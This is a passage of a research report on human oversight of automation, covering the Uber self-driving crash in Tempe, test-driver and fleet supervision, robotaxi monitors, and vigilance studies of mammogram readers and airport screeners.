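Uber banned its test drivers from using phones at the wheel, and the penalty for any breach was dismissal. Managers told the NTSB that they spot-checked video from the driver-facing cameras infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible breach. Uber kept a record only when a check found something, so it could not show how often it had checked. *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, also reported that the company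 could not supply any logs of phone checks. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched video of Vasquez before the crash.

The limited monitoring of test drivers was partly a choice. One supervisor told Wired that the company hadn't wanted the drivers to feel spied on, and that it mostly trusted them to police themselves. Jonathan Barentine, who oversaw their training in Tempe, had the impression that managers' regular checks and ride-alongs had dropped off. Managers were busy, and the company was pushing for more miles.

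Checking on the drivers would not have taken long. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 test drivers, or about 16 drivers each. A supervisor could have watched ten minutes of video of each driver in less than three hours a week. If Vasquez usually behaved as she did on the night of the crash, ten minutes would have been enough to see the problem.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 test drivers who had broken the phone rule, according to the NTSB. It dismissed nine and gave the other nine more training, although its policy called for dismissal. These figures don't give a violation rate. Dividing 18 by 254 gives 7%, but Uber also tested cars in other cities, its staff numbers changed during those eleven months, and nobody knows how many people it checked. The true share could be much higher, because the company rarely checked. Even the share among those it checked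 wouldn't be representative, because managers mostly checked people whom someone had already reported.

Two of the dismissed test drivers told Wired what they had done. Adam Caplinger, in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone in the car and reported himself. When managers showed him the video, he saw that he had kept typing after the car started moving, which he didn't remember. Flavio Beltran, in Tempe, photographed a plane's contrail, and a colleague in a passing car saw him. Beltran knew the rule well, having designed the garage poster reminding test drivers to leave their phones alone. Caplinger reported himself honestly but left out the worst part. An employer who relied on people to know the rules and report their own lapses would have missed much of what happened in both cases.

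### From two people to one

When Vasquez began her training, Uber put two people in each car. The driver watched the road, while the other person followed the car's planned path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. Wired reports that, ideally, the driver called out cyclists, pedestrians and stop signs, and the other person confirmed whether the system had detected them. This routine gave the driver a reason to keep looking even when the car was driving perfectly, and it meant a colleague would notice if she stopped.

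In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It had installed a tablet that made it easier to record events, and it told the NTSB that having one person per car allowed it to run more cars. Some employees heard that the purpose was to spread labor costs over more miles, which Uber denies. Caplinger and Beltran said they would never have taken their photos with a second person in the car. They had an interest in saying so, but the NTSB also thought a second person helped guard against hazards and reminded the driver of her responsibilities.

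Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers on 13 March 2018, five days before Herzberg died. He urged them to put a second person back in each car. He also complained that some of the test drivers seemed poorly trained and that they were damaging cars nearly every other day, according to Wired.

### The last six seconds

The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data and the video of Vasquez.

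| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object, then to bicycle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a bend, 243 feet from the point of impact | Looking down |
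| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision but suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it relied on its test drivers to cover this known weakness. It had trained the drivers to expect jaywalking, and they told investigators that they encountered it routinely.

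The one-second delay was also deliberate. Uber wanted to avoid hard braking for false alarms and to give the test driver time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

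The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, while Vasquez had about one. The investigators concluded that if Vasquez had been attentive, she would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. However, the drivers on Volvo's test track had a similar amount of time to respond, and more than a quarter of them still crashed. Vasquez had more practice at taking over than they did, so she might well have done better, but she could have crashed even if she had been watching the road.

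Those six seconds were typical of her drive. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in the final three minutes. Her behavior fits the pattern of learned carelessness.

The car alerted her to take control once, about 19 minutes before the crash, and she did so three seconds later, so she could evidently respond to an alarm. The training had also prepared her for failures that came without an alarm, but she could notice those only if she was watching the road.

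### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB found that the test driver's knowledge of how the system operated played no part in the crash, and neither did fatigue. The finding about knowledge rules out the simplest argument for more instruction. The Williston investigation had left room for that argument, but Vasquez had received the instruction and understood the system.

The NTSB concluded that the crash was probably caused by Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her personal phone. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, its "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators", and its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. The NTSB attributed all three to a weak safety culture. For example, Uber had a policy of testing its drivers for drugs, but it never tested Vasquez, even after the crash, when her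 supervisor came to the scene.

These findings support two readings. The first is that training failed even in a workplace. Uber screened its test drivers, gave them three weeks of instruction and practice, tested them, paid them and threatened to dismiss them for using a phone. Vasquez still looked away for a third of the drive, much as the volunteers in the Boston field trial became distracted. Supporters of the limits position can also cite the NTSB, which described people as very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

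On the second reading, Uber didn't use the powers it had as an employer. It rarely watched the video from its camera, and it removed the colleague who would have seen Vasquez looking down. That night, her only supervision was a rule and a poster. Calling this a failure of the workplace is therefore misleading, because Uber had given up most of what made her situation different from a car owner's. The NTSB's only recommendation to Uber was to finish setting up a safety management system, a company-wide way of finding and controlling risks that includes training.

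The second reading fits the details better, but it relies on an untested assumption. The NTSB said regular video reviews could have uncovered phone use and helped supervisors coach people. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that Vasquez would have changed her behavior or that her replacement would have been more attentive. Uber had already dismissed nine people for using their phones, which did not deter her. The penalty may have meant little because the chance of getting caught was so small, or even a good chance of getting caught might not have kept her eyes on the road through a seventy-third uneventful trip.

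A single crash can't show how often trained test drivers fail, or how much worse they would have been without the course. Investigators studied Vasquez because someone died, and they did not compare her with test drivers who had the same training and watched the road. Uber's cars were covering 84,000 miles a week by late 2017, according to Wired, and its test drivers may have corrected many errors in those miles. The crash also can't separate the effect of working alone from that of the missing video checks, because both applied to Vasquez. It does show that a thorough course, with practice and tests, does not guarantee attention.

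### Misconduct or complacency

The Tempe crash may reflect misconduct rather than a failure of vigilance. Police found that Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television talent show for about 42 minutes before the crash, and that on the video she seemed to smirk or laugh at times while looking down (Sperling, 2018). Research on vigilance mostly concerns people who are trying to pay attention and can't keep it up, whereas someone who streams a show at work isn't trying. If this was simply misconduct, the remedy is discipline, and the crash is poor evidence about what a conscientious recruiter would do.

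Her lawyers, however, said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a staff messaging program on a work phone on her knee, according to Newsday (2023). That would make her employer's software the distraction. But she had first told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat and she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. The accounts differ on which device she was looking at, but in all of them she was looking away from the road.

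The NTSB saw both misconduct and complacency in the test driver's behavior. It called her longest look away a clear example of deliberate distraction and her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". In a separate statement, its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, asked why anyone would do this and answered that she had made the same trip successfully 73 times.

The driver's show began at 9:16 pm, before the car reached a public road, and her longest look down came on the first of her two loops. She was distracted early in the drive, so a vigilance decrement doesn't explain what she did. Complacency built up over months of uneventful driving could explain it, and so could plain disregard for the rules. The two are hard to separate, because the rule against phones is much easier to break in a car that seems to need no help. Test drivers told Wired that it was easier to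 stay focused in the early days, when the cars made frequent and dramatic mistakes.

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, misconduct is a failure of intentions and a wandering mind is a failure of self-control. An employer needs to know which problem it has, because a lecture on staying alert will not help someone who has decided not to watch the road. However, regular checks of the video would have exposed either.

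### The prosecution

The criminal case dealt only with Vasquez. Wamsley reports in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* that an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, which carried a sentence of four to eight years. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday reports. Under the plea agreement, the court could reclassify the offence as a misdemeanor if she completed probation.

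At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that a crash had only been a matter of time because Uber had sent her out without a second employee. The overseer took the blame, as Green had warned, although Uber did reach financial settlements with Herzberg's family. Vasquez's training made it harder for her to argue that she hadn't understood the job.

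### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with new arrangements, which the NTSB described in detail.

| | Before the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One, since autumn 2017 | Two |
| Monitoring of the test driver | Video that supervisors rarely watched | A camera system that sounds a chime when she looks away for several seconds and sends her supervisor a report |
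| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Training | At least three weeks | At least three weeks, with more on distraction and fatigue, and a new test every year |
| Phone rule | Part of a general policy booklet | A separate policy that each test driver signs |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off while Uber's system was driving | On |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

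Uber improved the training, but most of its changes were to supervision, staffing and the car itself. Supporters of the job-design position would recommend these changes, but the fact that Uber made them is only weak evidence for that position, because a company under investigation has good reason to change everything it can.

The NTSB concluded only that the second person and the real-time monitoring begin to address the failures of oversight that contributed to the crash, and it said the same of Uber's wider safety plans. When the NTSB published its report in November 2019, Uber was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and did not expect to complete its safety management system until 2024. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, the NTSB's chairman, Sumwalt (2019), told a Senate committee that he remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other companies doing similar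 tests.

In 2020, Uber announced the sale of the division to Aurora, another self-driving company, for $4 billion, according to BusinessLive's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). Uber's test drivers therefore worked under the new rules for about two years at most, and at first on a much easier route. Because Uber introduced the changes together, even a long period without a crash would not have shown which of them helped.

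The new cameras would probably have caught Vasquez within minutes, because she looked down for several seconds at a time throughout the drive. They would be less useful with a test driver who watches the road but assumes the car will brake, as some drivers on Volvo's track did.

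## Test-driver and fleet records: what supervision adds to training

Unlike a car owner, a recruiter who checks an AI system's rankings has an employer, and he also does a different kind of task. If he proved more reliable than the car owner, either difference could explain it. A test driver has an employer too, but does nearly the same task as the car owner. People who drive or supervise vehicles for a living are therefore the closest comparison for working out what an employer adds.

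The comparison is imperfect because cars under development make more mistakes than cars on sale, which gives test drivers more reason to keep watching. A good safety record could therefore reflect the cars' frequent errors as much as good management.

### Google's employees on camera

In autumn 2012, Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees outside the project who had volunteered to use them on the freeway part of their commute. Waymo, the company that the project later became, gives a first-hand account in *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). Google told the volunteers that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew they would be on camera.

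Over the following weeks they paid less attention than they had promised. One man turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* adds that people texted while driving, although Google had said it would take the car away from anyone who broke the rules. The article takes its account from a talk by John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive. One employee fell asleep, according to Matousek's *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system similar to Tesla's*. Krafcik called the findings "pretty scary" when Waymo showed journalists the videos, which CleanTechnica (2017) dates to 2013. Google gave up on the system and decided to build cars that would need no human help.

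The volunteers had an employer, instructions and a camera, and their attention still lapsed. But in most respects they were more like car owners than test drivers. Watching the road was not their job, and Google had chosen them for their long commutes, not their skill at it. In its account, Waymo mentions instructions but no course or practice. The penalty was losing a convenient car, and Waymo doesn't say that anyone lost one. It also doesn't say how many people took part or how long they looked away, and it was using the story to explain why it had stopped working on driver assistance. The trial is good evidence that a camera alone doesn't keep people attentive, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a camera when a manager watches the footage and acts on it.

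### Waymo's measures against fatigue

Waymo still needed people to supervise its cars during testing. In 2022 it published a framework for managing their fatigue, which Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, in *Waymo's fatigue risk management framework*, divide into prevention, monitoring and mitigation. Training is one of its five parts. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022) describes how they work:

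- Continued education teaches test drivers to prevent fatigue and to recognise it in themselves.
- In regular surveys, they rate their own alertness. Supervisors can respond with a break or some exercise, but are not supposed to use the answers to judge performance.
- A monitoring system in the car can sound a tone, vibrate the seat and flash a light. It can also send live video to someone elsewhere.
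- Small tasks during monotonous stretches, such as pressing a button on the steering wheel, keep the driver's mind active.
- Schedules include enough breaks and time off, and a test driver who is too tired to drive can do other work that day.

Favaro, who led Waymo's research on safety practices, told Axios (*Smart cars' biggest safety risk?*, 2022) that cameras help but technology alone isn't the solution.

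*Systems And Methods For Detecting And Dynamically Mitigating Driver Fatigue* (Hutchings, Mercay and colleagues, 2020), a Waymo patent application, shows how the small tasks could work. In its example, the computer waits until the driver has done nothing for 20 minutes or 10 miles. Then a voice asks her to press a particular button, such as volume up. If she presses the wrong one or doesn't respond within about ten seconds, it asks again. After a second failure, the system can alert a dispatcher, who can speak to her or look at her on video. Drivers who have recently made mistakes get more prompts, and the computer holds prompts back when drivers need to give the road their full attention.

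An employer can provide this supervision and a car maker mostly can't, because it needs a dispatcher with the authority to take someone off the road. But answering a spoken request shows that a person is awake and doesn't show that she is watching the road. Someone streaming a television show could press volume up without raising her eyes. A 20-minute limit would also have produced its first prompt too late for Vasquez, who had last interacted with her car about 19 minutes before the crash in Tempe.

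The same application describes a second method that is better suited to detecting inattention. A camera tracks the driver's gaze, and the computer compares it with where she should be looking, given the planned route and the objects around the car. This would identify a driver who is awake but looking at the wrong things.

Waymo may not have used the design in the patent application in that form. The 2022 framework has a similar limitation as evidence, because Favaro and colleagues present it as a proposal and their summary gives no figures for how many lapses it prevented. Waymo does seem to have taken fatigue seriously for some time, since *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) mentions a fatigue programme that was already running. These sources don't establish which parts of the 2022 framework Waymo's test drivers work under today.

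### Operators who were awake but did not look

Fatigue may not be the main problem. Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, studied all eight people who supervised small automated buses on a 3.7-km route in Linköping, Sweden. The operators were a very promising group. Their employer had picked them from its bus drivers for their good health and dedication, and they averaged more than 16 years' experience of driving buses. They had completed a four-day course on the shuttles, with theory and practice, and could take short breaks when they needed them.

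In May 2021, the operators wore eye-tracking glasses during the first and last hours of a shift. For six places on the route, the researchers had decided beforehand where an operator needed to look, for example to both sides before joining a road. The operators failed to look left in 21% of the cases where they should have, right in 38%, and behind them in 58%. They spent 3% of the time looking at their phones, although some of that was for work.

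The operators were not especially tired. Most rated themselves as alert throughout, and in a separate two-month study only about 1% of their ratings before or after a shift reached the level the researchers counted as sleepy. They also divided their attention between directions in almost the same way in the last hour as in the first, so a decline in vigilance over time doesn't explain the missed glances well either. The shuttles had been running for over a year by then, so the operators may have settled into a habit of relying on the vehicle to monitor the sides and rear.

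Some of the missed glances may have nothing to do with automation. Eye-tracking glasses don't register what people see in the corner of the eye, and the researchers did not record the same operators driving an ordinary bus. The shuttles also travelled at about 13 km/h, and nothing went wrong during the recorded laps. On other days, though, shuttles had run red lights and driven over obstacles without the operator stepping in.

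Ahlström and colleagues call their results a best case, because the employer managed fatigue well and the site was small. The operators knew the glasses were recording their eyes, but nobody corrected them at the time because the researchers analysed the video later. The operators' lapses are evidence against the view that workplace training can make oversight effective, but they are not decisive, since the course may have included little practice with failures.

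### The industry's own rules

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of companies developing self-driving cars, issued a voluntary practice for test drivers in November 2019, the month the NTSB published its report on Tempe. The practice covers how to choose, train and oversee the drivers, and it uses all four of an employer's powers (AVSC, 2019).

| Power | What the practice recommends |
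|---|---|
| Select | Three years' driving experience, no serious violation in the past three years, a driving test, drug and background checks, and interviews to find people who expect the technology to fail |
| Train | Classroom and closed-course lessons, practice with deliberately introduced faults, written and practical tests, then supervised driving on public roads |
| Supervise | A 15-minute break every two hours, no personal devices, a second person in the car during early testing, and a system that monitors the driver's state |
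| Audit | Periodic review of trip data if the monitoring system gives no real-time alerts, regular re-evaluation, and retraining for people whose skills have slipped |

The training is close to what the Berlin experiments would suggest. Trainees learn to recognise when a car is working badly and to take over, and they repeat this in refresher courses because such faults are rare on public roads. The interviews are more relevant than a clean driving licence. AVSC wants people who are interested in new technology but not naively confident in it.

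AVSC doesn't treat training as sufficient. It notes that as the software improves and errors become rarer, test drivers have to stay vigilant for longer, and that monitoring them may then matter more. Supporters of the limits position make much the same argument. Yet AVSC recommends the second person only for early testing, so a company can follow the recommendation and still remove that person when errors are becoming rare. Supervision then depends on the camera. Where the camera gives no warnings, someone has to review the recordings "periodically", but AVSC doesn't specify how often, so Uber's occasional checks before the crash might have counted if the word were read generously.

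The practice has since become more established. SAE International decided to incorporate it into its own road-testing guidance and to upgrade that guidance to a recommended practice. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited the test-driver procedures of another developer, Argo AI, in December 2021, and AVSC announced in February 2023 that Waymo had joined. In July 2026, SAE added a way for test drivers to have their skills examined and certified, described in SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026). An audit can show that a company has a rule about watching the road, and an examination can show that a driver is able to take over in time, but Vasquez was already subject to such a rule and able to take over.

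### How fast test drivers take over

California has required companies that test automated cars to report every disengagement, an occasion when the automation switches off or the test driver takes over. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave precise response times. When the system failed and alerted them, test drivers took control after an average of 0.83 seconds at Google and 0.84 seconds at Mercedes-Benz, across 652 cases.

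The test drivers were quick by comparison with the people in research cited by Waymo's 2015 account, who needed five to eight seconds to regain control of a partly automated car safely. Some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. The comparison overstates the test drivers' advantage, because taking hold of the wheel is only the first step in regaining control safely. But it does suggest that they were ready to act when the car told them to.

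Dixit and colleagues also found that responses became slower as the company's cars covered more miles, which they attribute to growing trust. The correlation was 0.161 for Google and 0.122 for Mercedes. Both are statistically significant but very weak, with accumulated miles accounting for less than 3% of the variation in response times at either company. The miles are also the company's total rather than each driver's, so a new driver would be counted as having the whole fleet's experience. The finding is consistent with complacency, but it can't show that any particular test driver slowed down.

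More importantly, reaction times were measured from when the car sounded an alert. The failures that worry people about human oversight mostly come without an alert, like the one in Tempe. For these, the more useful records are the cases in which Google's test drivers took over on their own initiative because safety required it, which happened 69 times in 424,331 miles. Google's simulations found that 13 of these cases would have ended in a collision if the driver hadn't taken over, or about one every 33,000 miles. In the same period Google's cars had nine crashes, and Dixit and colleagues report that the Google car was not at fault in any of them.

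On these figures, trained people caught rare and dangerous errors in an actual job, apparently without missing one that led to a crash. That is some of the best evidence against the view that such people can't be dependable. But the simulations were Google's own, and an error that a test driver missed would go unrecorded if nobody was in the way. In February 2016, just after the reporting period, a Google car sideswiped another vehicle after its software wrongly predicted that the vehicle would give way. The reports also don't show how closely Google supervised its test drivers, so we can't tell from them whether the course or the supervision accounts for the results.

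Test drivers also took over more often in months when the automation failed more often (a correlation of 0.73). Dixit and colleagues read this as a sign of lower trust, but bad software or difficult roads might equally have caused both the failures and the takeovers.

### Video and coaching in truck fleets

The clearest measurements of the effects of supervision come from people driving without automation. In the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's 2010 report *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System*, Hickman and Hanowski of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute evaluated a camera system at two American trucking companies. The device behind the rear-view mirror filmed the road and the driver's face, and recorded events that suggested unsafe driving.

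During the first four weeks, the device recorded events, but drivers got no feedback and their managers could not see the recordings. For the next 13 weeks, a light flashed whenever the device recorded an event, and managers could watch the video and coach the driver about it. Recorded events per 10,000 miles fell by 38.1% at the long-haul company and by 52.2% at the local delivery company.

The camera was in the cab throughout, so its presence can't explain the fall. The difference was that someone could now see the recordings and talk to the driver about them. Google's volunteers had the camera and the threat, but Waymo's account doesn't mention anyone coaching them. The comparison is loose, but it supports the idea that a recording improves behavior mainly when somebody uses it.

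The study had no randomised control group, so changes in weather, traffic or routes may have contributed to the fall. Only 77 of the 100 drivers whose trucks had recorders completed data collection, and the p-values of 0.046 and 0.03 leave a fair amount of uncertainty. The flashing light and the coaching began together, so their separate effects are unknown. This matters to employers because a light costs much less than a manager's time. Both were still in place when the study ended, so it provides no evidence about how drivers behave once feedback stops. Thirteen weeks is also short compared with the months in which complacency can build up.

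It is harder to say whether the method would work for someone supervising a machine. A truck driver who follows too closely sooner or later has to brake hard, which the recorder can detect. A test driver who looks at her lap on a clear road causes no such event, because the car keeps driving well. To coach her, a manager would need a camera that tracked her eyes, or would have to watch video of uneventful driving.

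### Robotaxis and their monitors

Since 2025, some robotaxis have carried paying passengers with an employee on board. Tesla's service in Austin, Texas, launched in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025). The observer's controls matter as much as his attention. If he had only a button that stops the car, instead of a wheel and pedals, he could not steer around a pedestrian or do anything about a truck approaching from behind. He would have less causal power, in Sterz and colleagues' terms, and training would not make up for it.

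Some of the people involved work remotely. Companies report crashes of automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four further reports from Tesla, one of them about a collision classified as involving a remote operator. A blogger, Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted five interventions by remote operators in the reports available in November 2026. Waymo's remote staff had a narrower role, at least in 2020, when they could assist the car but not drive it.

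Tesla has also begun to do without a driver's controls. Its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, began carrying passengers in Austin in September 2026, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*, reports. In its first two months the service had eight crashes, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. It is tempting to compare the crash rates of cars with and without a monitor, and to credit him with the difference. That doesn't work, because a crash rate combines the quality of the software with the quality of the oversight. Leaving aside crashes that other road users cause,

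crashes = software errors that would cause a crash × (1 − share the monitor catches)

The three fleets below are invented, but they show the problem.

| Fleet | Dangerous software errors per million miles | Share the monitor catches | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 90% | 2 |
| B | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0% | 2 |

All three have the same crash rate, although the monitor in fleet A prevents 18 crashes per million miles and the one in fleet C prevents almost none. Comparing a fleet's crash rates before and after its monitors leave is not much more informative, because a company normally removes them when it thinks the software has improved, and it may change the cars or the streets they serve at the same time. Crash rates could even make monitors look harmful, since a cautious company will put them in the cars it trusts least.

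Crash reports would be more informative if companies also had to publish every intervention, with an assessment of what would have happened without it, as Google did for its 69 takeovers. The reports would then show 18 prevented crashes for fleet A and none for fleet C. Someone would still have to check the assessments, because a company that wants to remove its monitors has an incentive to find that they were never needed.

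### Training with and without supervision

None of these records compares trained test drivers who had continuous supervision with equally trained ones who didn't. The case against relying on training alone is based mainly on the shuttle operators and Vasquez, who had all gone through selection and a practical course. Google's test drivers show that trained people can do the job well, but their record doesn't show that training alone was enough.

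The case for adding supervision is plausible but indirect. The truck study is the only one here that measured behavior before and after managers began to use the video, and its drivers were not overseeing a machine. Still, even half of its 40% or 50% reduction in unsafe events would be well worth having among test drivers. Companies that follow AVSC's practice already record where their test drivers look. They could settle much of the question by introducing video reviews at some sites a few months before others and publishing how often drivers at each site looked away from the road.

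The hiring company would find it harder to copy the coaching than to install a camera. A manager can see on video that a test driver is looking at her phone, but a recruiter looks the same whether he is approving a good ranking or a bad one. To coach him, his manager would first have to find out which rankings were wrong.

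## Field studies: experts who search for rare faults

Some employers can find out when an inspector has missed something, so researchers can measure how well people detect rare faults during ordinary work. If a breast-screening reader overlooks a cancer, the woman may later develop symptoms that reveal it. Many airports add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and record whether the screener spots them. Both jobs require people to keep looking for something that is rarely there, though neither involves overseeing an AI system. Laboratory research suggests that people soon get worse at this kind of search.

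That research began in the 1940s, when the British Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it made a double jump. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour and then more slowly, according to a review by Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. A similar decline among experts at work would support the view that attention fails in offices as it does in cars.

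### Breast screening

In England, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They work through the images in batches, normally in the same order. If vigilance falls during a batch, both readers will be less attentive when they reach the last women. Reversing the order for one reader would prevent any woman's images from coming late in the batch for both. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested this in a randomised trial called CO-OPS, with 1.19 million women at 46 screening centres. Reversing the order made no detectable difference, with cancer found in 0.88% of women when the orders were opposite and 0.87% when they were the same.

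This is only weak evidence against a vigilance decrement, because a typical batch had 35 women and took less than half an hour. But many readers went straight from one batch to the next, so the trial's records also covered longer periods. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used these records to study 360 readers and 1,069,566 women. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of the women, and another 2,046 developed symptoms of it within three years. For each decision, the researchers counted how many women the reader had examined since their last break of at least 20 minutes. They followed readers up to the 200th woman, which took most readers more than two hours.

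| Women examined since the last break | Share recalled for tests | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

The readers became faster and recalled fewer women, but the share of women in whom they found cancer did not change significantly. So nearly all the recalls they avoided were false alarms. In a programme that screens 2 million women a year, the difference between the first and last rows would be 28,400 recalls.

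Easier cases at the end of a session probably do not explain the fall in recalls. In half of the batches, one reader's last cases were the other's first, yet both readers recalled fewer women as they went on. Recalls also fell when the researchers compared only sessions above a given length, so the fall did not arise because quick readers chose longer sessions.

However, the lack of a significant change does not rule out a moderate decline. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five women examined (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, that compounds to a fall of about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

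A Norwegian study, *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021), did find a fall in detection. It analysed 2.9 million readings by position in the batch. Over the first 100 cases, radiologists found 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women, a relative fall of 5%, and raised 10 fewer false alarms per 1,000. The English estimate for 100 cases is similar, a fall of about 4%, but the Norwegian study had more readings and could detect a smaller effect. Radiologists may also have put difficult cases aside for later, which would distort the result. Together, the studies suggest that experienced readers lose little or nothing in detection over an hour or two, far less than Mackworth's observers did.

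### Why the readers held up

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues offer several explanations. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, whereas a radar signal disappears. Readers also set their own pace and choose when to rest, and they want to find cancers for the patients' sake, not because an experimenter told them to. The study varied none of these conditions, so it can't show how much each one matters.

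Laboratory tests of radiologists suggest that pace matters. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues re-analysed six earlier studies in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (2014). The share of abnormal cases that readers identified fell most, by 41 percentage points, in a test with 100 CT scans that scrolled past at a fixed speed. It fell by 8 points in a test with 100 chest X-rays and rose by 15 points in short sessions of 27 mammograms. These studies differed in many other ways, including the type of image, and no patient's health depended on the answers.

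The amount of material people review at once may also affect their accuracy. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, a training study, overall accuracy tended to worsen when people read more than 50 scans in one batch. An MRI scan contains more images than a mammogram, so readers may tire sooner.

Wider research on what affects the vigilance decrement agrees with much of this. Hemmerich and colleagues report that people tend to do better with control over the pace, signals that stand out, and breaks. Rewards help only briefly, and lack of sleep makes the decline worse. Performance can decline on both very demanding and very undemanding tasks. One study found no decline at moderate demand, but later work hasn't always replicated this.

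The psychologist Hancock makes a more radical objection, arguing that experimenters largely create the vigilance decrement by forcing people to keep watch on a dull task. In their review, Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers of automated cars get worse at detecting critical events over time even in realistic conditions. They also accept the mammography result, so the important difference may be between kinds of task rather than between the laboratory and real life.

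Mammogram readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day. The rate fell as they worked, rose to about 4.7% after a short break, and then fell again. Breaks therefore brought back some false alarms without a detectable gain in cancers found. The researchers recommend letting readers work through up to 200 cases without interruption if they wish. Compulsory breaks like Uber's might bring no benefit in some kinds of oversight.

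The readers' employer also trained and audited them thoroughly. To work in the screening programme, they needed formal accreditation and had to read at least 5,000 cases a year. Every year they took a test on a standard set of images and compared their results with their colleagues'. Each month, their centres reviewed cancers that had appeared between screening rounds. The readers' reliability through long sessions is some evidence for workplace training, but they all worked under the same system, so the study can't separate the effect of training from that of regular feedback or self-paced work.

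### Airport screeners

European rules limit continuous X-ray screening of cabin baggage to 20 minutes, after which the screener must take a break or do another task. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, got permission to relax this limit at an international airport for four months. They let 22 screeners work for up to 60 minutes, stopping earlier if they felt tired, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The screeners worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint and had up to 20 seconds for each bag.

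The two groups detected almost the same share of the artificial weapons, 85.5% and 85.7%. In the group with longer sessions, detection stayed steady over time when screeners handled bags at a slow or average rate, but fell when they handled them quickly, as they did for about 15% of images. But the sessions averaged only 35 minutes, and screeners who felt tired could leave, so the study provides little evidence about people who have to stay for the full hour.

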